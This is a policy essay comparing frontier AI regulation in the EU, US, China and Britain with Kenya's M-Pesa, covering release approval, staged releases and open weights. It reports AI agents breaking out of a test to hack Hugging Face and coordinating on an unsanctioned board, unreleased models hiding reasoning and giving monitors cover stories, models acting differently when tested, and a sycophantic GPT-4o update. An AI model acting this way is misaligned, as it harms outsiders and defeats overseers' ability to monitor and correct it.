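Most binding rules for frontier AI took effect after hundreds of millions of people were using it, and few let a government hold back a new model. China is the main exception, because a company there must satisfy regulators before it opens a chatbot to the public. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to release one. In the United States, three state laws require safety plans and incident reports, and federal testing before release is voluntary. After AI systems hacked several companies in the summer of 2026, senators began drafting a bill that would let the US government block a release, but it has not become law.

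### A test for fait accompli

A rule can come very late and still change a great deal, as the limits on leaded petrol did, while an early rule may only describe what companies were already doing. Whether the rule lets a public body delay or stop a release is therefore a better test than its date. That power gives officials some leverage over the next model even when they can do little about the last one. A rule that lacks it and requires only what the leading companies already did mostly records their decisions.

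Some rules, such as Illinois's mandatory audits, impose a new duty without letting anyone stop a release. Even a strict rule does little if it exempts the systems people already use.

The test suits AI because companies replace their models often. ChatGPT has been available since November 2022, so any rule written now is late for the product, but it can still be early for the model that OpenAI releases next year. Users would lose little if that model were blocked, because they would keep the one they have.

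| Rule | Main duty | In force | Systems already on the market | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Must comply by August 2027 | Only afterwards, by ordering a withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Safety checks before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly exempt unless the design changes significantly | Yes, but companies usually do the checks themselves |
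| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | January 2026 | Framework applies, but no transparency report until the model changes substantially | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus yearly audits | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same as in California | No |
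| US executive order | None, since testing is voluntary | June 2026 | Not addressed | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing | August 2023 | No exemption | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier AI | None | None | No |

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that release a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data and give technical documentation to firms that build on it. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

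The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before the public does, but the developer doesn't need its permission to go ahead.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026. Because Article 93 applies once a model is released, it will become harder to use as people come to depend on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. The code helps a little because its signatories promised to send the Commission a safety report before each release.

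Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, they don't have to retrain an old model if that would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. This exemption will probably apply to few popular chatbots, because companies retire models quickly. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about 18 months before the deadline. The exemption matters more for a firm that built software on an old model and never updated the software.

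The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for credit, have a more lasting exemption. Makers must check that these systems, which may run on a frontier model, meet the Act's requirements before selling them. But a system sold before the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

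Those rules were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products, 2 August 2028. It explains that lawmakers postponed the rules so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

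That is a reasonable concern, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. But the postponement also exempts more systems. A hiring system that goes on sale in early 2027 would have needed checks under the old timetable and may now never need them, much as old chemicals stayed in use in the United States.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause. The deadlines for general-purpose models did not change, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. The EU has therefore delayed its rules on how people use AI more than its rules on frontier models.

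### What California and New York left out

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold.

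In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of the later law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill required them to consider how a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, so its drafters had already thought about AI systems becoming embedded.

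The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry. Both explanations may be true, since "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard that companies had good reason to complain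 about.

Users' dependence doesn't explain these decisions well, because both prohibitions were aimed mainly at new models and people would have kept the chatbots they had. Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This looks more like the structural power Safaricom has through its taxes, since a governor can worry about losing an industry before anyone depends on its products.

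Illinois went further than the other two states. From January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which also describes competence requirements and conflict-of-interest checks for auditors. Law firms disagree about which other requirements start in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives that date for safety frameworks, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives it for transparency reports. An auditor can report a serious failure, but nobody can use the report to hold back a model.

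### Washington's voluntary tests

The US government has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites companies to have their models tested for hacking ability. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Companies may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of power grids. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

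The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If NSA testers found that a model could hack into banks, they could warn its developer, but the order would not authorise them to delay its release.

The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the text, the measures it uses or its start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

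Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let companies train their models for it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-funded research centres as independent assessors, since they hold security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for funding.

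Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's testing centre had already agreed with major developers to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre now has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

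Voluntary testing can still influence a company, because a developer seeking government contracts may not want to ignore an NSA warning. Kenya's central bank also relied on an informal arrangement, and it worked well. But Safaricom would not launch M-Pesa without the bank's letter, whereas an American developer can release a model even if the testers object.

### Approval in China and voluntary testing in Britain

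China put its rule in place before most of its public had a chatbot. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and Baidu, a Chinese search company, had been testing its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with a limited group since March 2023. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before launching. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, once it had approval.

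The technical standard for the assessment requires companies to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A company must show that its model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable questions, so a company can't pass by making it refuse everything.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process in China, so requiring approval before launch hasn't prevented a large industry from growing. It may still have slowed companies down or kept some out, which the number of approvals doesn't measure. The process is a poor model for controlling catastrophic risk, because much of it concerns political content. The measures exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so an internal model or one sold only abroad can avoid the check. Still, the measures show that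 a government can require approval if it acts while few people depend on the product.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the government has not introduced a bill. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release with the companies' consent.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated such principles should come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called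 for a bill in September.

Britain has a case for waiting for a G20 agreement, since the leading developers are mostly American and could respond to a strict British law by launching elsewhere first. But an agreement could take years, and until Parliament acts, a company can refuse to have a model tested or can release one that tested badly.

### Did the law copy the companies?

Company safety frameworks came before the laws that require them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that major developers already published such frameworks. It also says that it aims to increase transparency and that safety will depend partly on the developers, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) records. MultiState's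 *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard.

A company that already pays for safety work has a reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules, as American refiners did once they had invested in unleaded petrol. OpenAI's support therefore doesn't prove that the laws are empty. Governments also had some part in the frameworks, since it was at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 that 16 companies promised to publish them.

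SB 53 also makes the frameworks harder to ignore. A company that drops a commitment from its framework must publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If the framework forbids releasing a dangerous model without certain safeguards and the company releases it anyway, California can fine the company. None of the three state laws comes closer to controlling a release, but this control is weak because the company writes the framework, can loosen it, and would pay at most $1 million per violation.

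The federal government has relied even more on existing practice. On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, external auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

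Independent evaluation is a less clear case of law following practice. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

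Illinois had made audits compulsory in July, before either announcement, so the law may have encouraged the companies as much as it copied them. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company complies with its legal duties, while someone working inside the company may spot a problem that its framework doesn't cover. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and a bad report from them can lead to a regulatory order. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let their evaluators in, and no law requires them to keep doing so.

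### Have the incidents reopened the question?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had hacked other companies during testing (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Taylor, who set up the federal testing centre, concludes that the government needs public, standard tests.

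California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to be careful. A lawsuit needs no new statute or approval system, but it comes after the harm, and appeals could take years.

The attack also shows a limit of the fait accompli test. The agents did the damage while they were being tested, so a power to block releases might not have prevented it. SB 53 partly covers this, because large developers must send summaries to the state about the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. China's approval process would not have covered it, since it applies to services for the public.

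In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the headline is right that the bill would cover current systems, it would face every obstacle to restricting an embedded product. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would be politically easier to enforce, because the public doesn't depend on what developers do in their laboratories.

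A Senate draft may have better prospects. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) relays a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune is negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how strong the government's power should be.

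This draft would meet the test that no American law in force meets. The incidents have clearly changed what politicians will discuss, since the president's June order ruled out using its testing scheme as a licensing system. Even the September accord said it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". But on the day he signed the accord, Trump also promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. The day before, OpenAI had itself decided to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

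For now, the view that law has followed the companies fits the United States best, because every American power to block a release is still a proposal. The view fits Europe less well and barely fits China.

Congress could also weaken existing rules. A December 2025 order already directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft from June 2026 would override state laws for three years. The Senate draft would override them too. Giving up Illinois's audits might be worthwhile if the federal government gained the power to block dangerous models. If negotiators dropped that power and kept the override, the country could end up with less oversight than it has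 now.

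## Where does the comparison with mobile money break down?

Frontier AI is easier to restrict than M-Pesa in some ways and harder in others. Developers replace their models within months, users can choose among several suppliers, and the models run on chips and data centres that some governments control. Users' dependence on one product is therefore less likely to stop a regulator from acting. But AI could cause harm that a refund would not repair, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files, and companies use their strongest models themselves before releasing them. A regulator that acts late may find it easier to restrict one AI product than M-Pesa, but the delay could do far more harm.

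### Does each new model give regulators a fresh start?

Kenyans have used the same M-Pesa service since 2007. Anthropic, by contrast, released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, about one every eight weeks, judging by the dates in its *Model deprecations*. It retired Opus 4.1 after a year and Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, after which requests to it fail.

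This turnover helps regulators, because setting conditions on an unreleased model interrupts nobody's work. Even after release, the previous model is usually still available. If a government ordered customers off Opus 5.5, they could return to Opus 5, which Anthropic plans to offer until at least July 2027. Anthropic already makes customers change models, though to newer ones.

But users bring expectations from one AI model to the next, so a regulator facing a new model is not in the position of Kenya's central bank in 2006, when Kenyans had no mobile money to lose. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Many users disliked the colder model. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1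 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. This suggests that a regulator who wanted colder chatbots would meet the same resistance with every release, though it doesn't show that the newer models cause as much reliance as GPT-4o did.

The fresh start is therefore real for a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, because nobody is used to having it, but much weaker for anything the previous model already did for people.

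Regulators would also have to work fast. The FDA's reviews of tobacco products took 507 days on average, and a review of Opus 4.1 at that pace would have ended months after Anthropic retired it. Deciding case by case also causes problems for companies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but says "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Fixed tests would be quicker and more predictable, though Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warned that developers might game them.

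Updates to an existing model can introduce new problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A rule that covered only new models would not have applied to that update. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), California and New York let each developer set its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures.

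### Do people depend on the model, the supplier or the capability?

M-Pesa has no close substitute, while several firms sell comparable AI models. How much these alternatives help a regulator depends on whether users have come to rely on one model's manner, one supplier's tools and contracts, or just having some AI that can do the job. Three kinds of event would distinguish these cases.

| What people depend on | The supplier retires one model | A government cuts off one supplier | A government restricts all comparable models |
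|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Serious disruption | Serious disruption | Serious disruption |
| The supplier | Little disruption | Serious disruption | Serious disruption |
| The capability | Little disruption | Little disruption | Serious disruption |

Some people clearly depend on a particular model. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts over eight months, concludes that a newer version does not always effectively replace the old one for its users. But both studies looked at people who were campaigning for GPT-4o, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so the studies show what dependence on a model is like but can't be used to estimate how common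 it is.

Attachment may also vary between countries. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that such attachment leaves regulators and companies less time to change a model without a backlash. The sample is tiny, but if the difference is real, the same order could meet far more resistance in Japan than in Britain.

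The US military's removal of Claude is the best evidence of dependence on a supplier. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that recertifying systems could take months, and that some users were delaying the switch while others planned to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Still, the work moved off Claude in about seven months, so the dependence was strong but temporary.

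No government has restricted all comparable models at once, so there is no direct evidence of dependence on the capability itself. Employers could gather some by timing staff on a task without AI, letting them use AI for a year, and then timing them without it again. If staff had become much slower, or none of them could still do the task, switching suppliers would not solve the problem.

The limited evidence suggests that most users could change models and that most organisations could change suppliers within months. Turnover and competition therefore protect a regulator's power over one company's product, but not over AI in general. Competition can also make companies less cautious, because when one refuses a customer on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) points out.

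### Which governments can reach the supplier?

Frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which sit in large data centres and often belong to cloud companies. A government can restrict chip sales, as the United States has done with exports to China since 2022. It can also inspect data centres or make cloud companies check who their customers are.

Kenya's government could also have switched off M-Pesa's equipment, but that would have stopped people's payments, whereas halting the training of a new AI model would not cut off any users. Chips are also scarce enough for a limit on them to matter. Anthropic, for example, says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

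Only a few countries have this power, mainly the United States and others that host the data centres or make the chips. Kenya's central bank could call in Safaricom's managers and ask for a demonstration. Most regulators face an American or Chinese developer whose staff and computers are abroad. They can block the service, as Italy and Indonesia did, but would struggle to inspect the model and can't delay its release elsewhere. Unless their market is as large as the European Union's, the developer can afford to leave. M-Pesa's history therefore makes oversight look easier than it would be for most countries.

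A ministry that relies on a foreign model could also lose access to it because of another government's decision. It can avoid that by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, but then no regulator can take the model back.

### Models that nobody can recall

M-Pesa's caps limited how much a thief could take in a day, and its trust account protected customers' money if Safaricom failed. Most of the possible harm was lost money, which someone could repay. A developer that runs a model on its own computers has some comparable protections. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can monitor use, limit how much each customer does, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

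OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because it ran the model itself. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues report that people download this model more than three million times a month from one website. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that websites can deter casual users by deleting a model. But the websites can't delete the copies people already have or make anyone install a fix.

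Developers of open-weight models accept this. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' files, helped to write a guide to managing the risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guide says that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the wider community must deal with the danger because nobody can reverse the release. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

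Suppose a developer runs a new model on its own computers for two weeks and then publishes the model's files. The developer can withdraw the model completely during those two weeks, but afterwards it can only stop offering its own copy.

One of the most durable protections is for a developer to filter dangerous material out of the data before training. Tse and colleagues explain that users can't reactivate an ability a model never learned, whereas a few harmful examples can undo safety training added later. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Casper and colleagues add that it is still unclear how well filtering can work for skills such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

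Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger at first comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

Open weights also protect users from disruption. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. M-Pesa's customers have no such protection. But the hospital's copy would also keep working if the model proved dangerous and regulators wanted it stopped.

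### Models in use before release

M-Pesa had to reach customers before it could do them much harm. An AI model can hurt outsiders while it is still in testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Companies also use unreleased models in their own work. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic was using such a model "heavily" for coding and other tasks, with no plan to release it.

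On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a cover story. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

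OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees share their view, so the story is better evidence of a serious argument inside the companies than of how dangerous the models are. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control.

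If developers do keep their best models to themselves, a rule that applies at release will never apply to those models, and turnover will give regulators no fresh chance to set conditions. Kwon and Casper find such gaps in all four sets of rules they examined. In the EU, developers must provide a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

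California and New York require companies to provide quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test results behind them. Both states also expect a company to review those risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid only the release of a model that broke its rules, so it could not stop internal use.

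Existing laws may apply more broadly than they seem to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to mean more than a public release. A company would probably contest that reading in court.

The public doesn't depend on an internal model, so an order to stop using it would cut off no customers. The order would still hurt the company, which uses the model for its own work. Kwon and Casper note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code. A regulator would have strong leverage over such a model if it knew the model existed.

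### Does test-and-learn suit AI?

M-Pesa's success still persuades people that rules should follow innovation. A commentary on Zawya, a business news site, credits Kenyan policymakers with letting M-Pesa develop before writing rules, but acknowledges that the boom also attracted unregulated firms offering risky investments and easy credit.

The best argument for treating AI the same way is that tests before release miss too much. Frontier models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, according to Tse and colleagues, so a good result may mean little. Outsiders found the flattery problem in a GPT-4o update only after its release, and OpenAI then corrected it for everyone at once. A regulator who had insisted on more tests first might have delayed the update and still missed the problem.

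Some forms of test-and-learn keep the early stages small. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a system under official supervision. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for how regulators could learn from the Act, describes sandboxes as the most established setting for companies and officials to learn from a concrete system. Annual reports pass on the lessons. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Security specialists tried it in controlled settings, more customers then used it on the company's computers, and Z.AI published the model's files only after safety evaluations. A staged release like this is closer to what Kenya's central bank did with its payment caps than releasing a model and waiting for complaints would be.

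The reply is that people can learn from a harm only if they survive it. M-Pesa's early mistakes would have cost some customers money, but if the first clear sign of a model's danger is an engineered epidemic, the lesson comes too late for the victims. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that some effects appear long after a decision, when small adjustments can't undo them.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each release seems acceptable. And if a new model can do something that earlier models couldn't, a regulator can infer little about its risks from the fact that ten earlier models caused no disaster.

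Test-and-learn therefore suits a chatbot that gives poor advice and runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can fix it and most users will recover. It is a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, especially if the model's files are public. From the start, Kenya's payment caps limited the damage M-Pesa could do. Nobody can yet put a similar limit on what a new frontier model might do, so regulators can't be sure that people will be able to recover from its mistakes.

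## What should be required before release, and what keeps a system restrictable afterwards?

The best safety requirements to impose before a developer releases a model or puts it to use are those that are hard to add after millions of people have started using it. They are independent testing, the regulator's right to data and inspection, a power to suspend the system, and an authorisation that expires unless the regulator renews it. Rules on prices, disclosure formats and most business conduct can wait. After release, the power to suspend stays usable only if customers can move to another supplier or manage without the system for a while. The EU and Britain already supervise some of the technology companies that banks rely on, but by early December 2026 neither had designated a specialist AI developer.

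### Which requirements can wait?

A requirement can wait if a regulator could impose it later without interrupting the service, and if someone could repair the harm done in the meantime.

| Requirement | Timing | What happens if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Before release | Untested products stay in use for decades |
| Data and inspection | Before release | Nobody has records of the early period |
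| Power to suspend | Before release | The regulator has the power but is afraid to use it |
| Expiring authorisation | Before release | The regulator has to take away a permanent permission |
| Prices | Later | Customers overpay until the rule arrives |
| Disclosure formats | Later | Customers know less for a time |
| Most conduct rules | Later | Repairable harm continues |

Of the possible requirements, testing has the strongest case for being done before release. American law let older chemicals stay in use without review, and three decades later the EPA had required tests on very few of them. The FDA did review drugs already on sale, but the main work took 22 years. A regulator that starts late also has to judge all the existing products at once, as the FDA found with e-cigarettes. The tester should also be independent. Kenya's central bank had M-Pesa tested before launch, but the consultancy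 that tested it had also developed its software.

It is less clear that rights to data and inspection must be required before release, because a company can hand over data while its service keeps running. Kenya's draft payments bill would add unannounced inspections 19 years after M-Pesa's launch. But if nobody records data in the first year, it can't be collected later. Kenya's central bank could study how people used M-Pesa because its 2007 letter had required records from the start. A developer that knows it will be inspected can also build its software to keep the logs inspectors will need.

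A legislature can at any time create a power to suspend a service, as Kenya's did in 2011. But by the time that law took effect, suspending M-Pesa would have cut off most of the country's adults. India's central bank stopped most of Paytm Payments Bank's business under banking law that predated the company, so it did not have to ask Parliament for a new power after Paytm had gained millions of customers.

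Regulators can also add expiry dates years after a system's release. Kenya introduced 12-month authorisations in 2014, when M-Pesa was seven years old. Expiry dates work best when the regulator could believably refuse to renew, as with Uber in London, where passengers had other cars to choose from. Yearly renewal puts little pressure on M-Pesa because everyone knows the central bank will renew.

Requirements that can wait until after release have mostly worked when they came late. Kenya's competition authority made companies show charges on the phone screen years after M-Pesa's launch, and Safaricom halved some loan charges in 2022 after a new president campaigned on the cost of credit. But a legislature may never pass a rule that can wait. Kenya's 2021 lending law left out most of the market, and by then many borrowers were already in trouble.

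Some conduct rules should be imposed early. One is a requirement to interoperate, because every new customer made M-Pesa harder to compete with during the seven years that Safaricom resisted interoperability. Another is a ban on publishing the files of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

By this sorting, some of what California and New York required first could have waited. Their laws require published safety frameworks and transparency reports but include no power to stop a release. The incident reports they require are more useful because they give officials a record from the beginning.

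### Mythos and the staged release

In a staged release, a developer makes a system available to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to proceed. If something goes wrong early, few people have been exposed to the fault or depend on the service.

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos models this way in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Willison reports that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Criminals could have used it to find the same flaws. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could look for weaknesses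 in their own products first (*Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

Anthropic later widened the group. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet, and it called building them "a major challenge".

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and gave Claude Mythos 5 to its existing partners. *Behold Mythos!* (DeepLearning.AI) describes the two as identical except for their safeguards. When Fable 5 detects a potentially high-risk request, it falls back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (ITPro, *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*). In September Anthropic updated both models and again limited the Mythos version to vetted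 partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

This was a sensible design. Anthropic staged the release by who the users were and what the model would do for them. For a hacking tool, both matter more than the number of users. The partners got time to repair their software. Anthropic also runs the models on computers it controls, so it can tighten the filters or withdraw either version.

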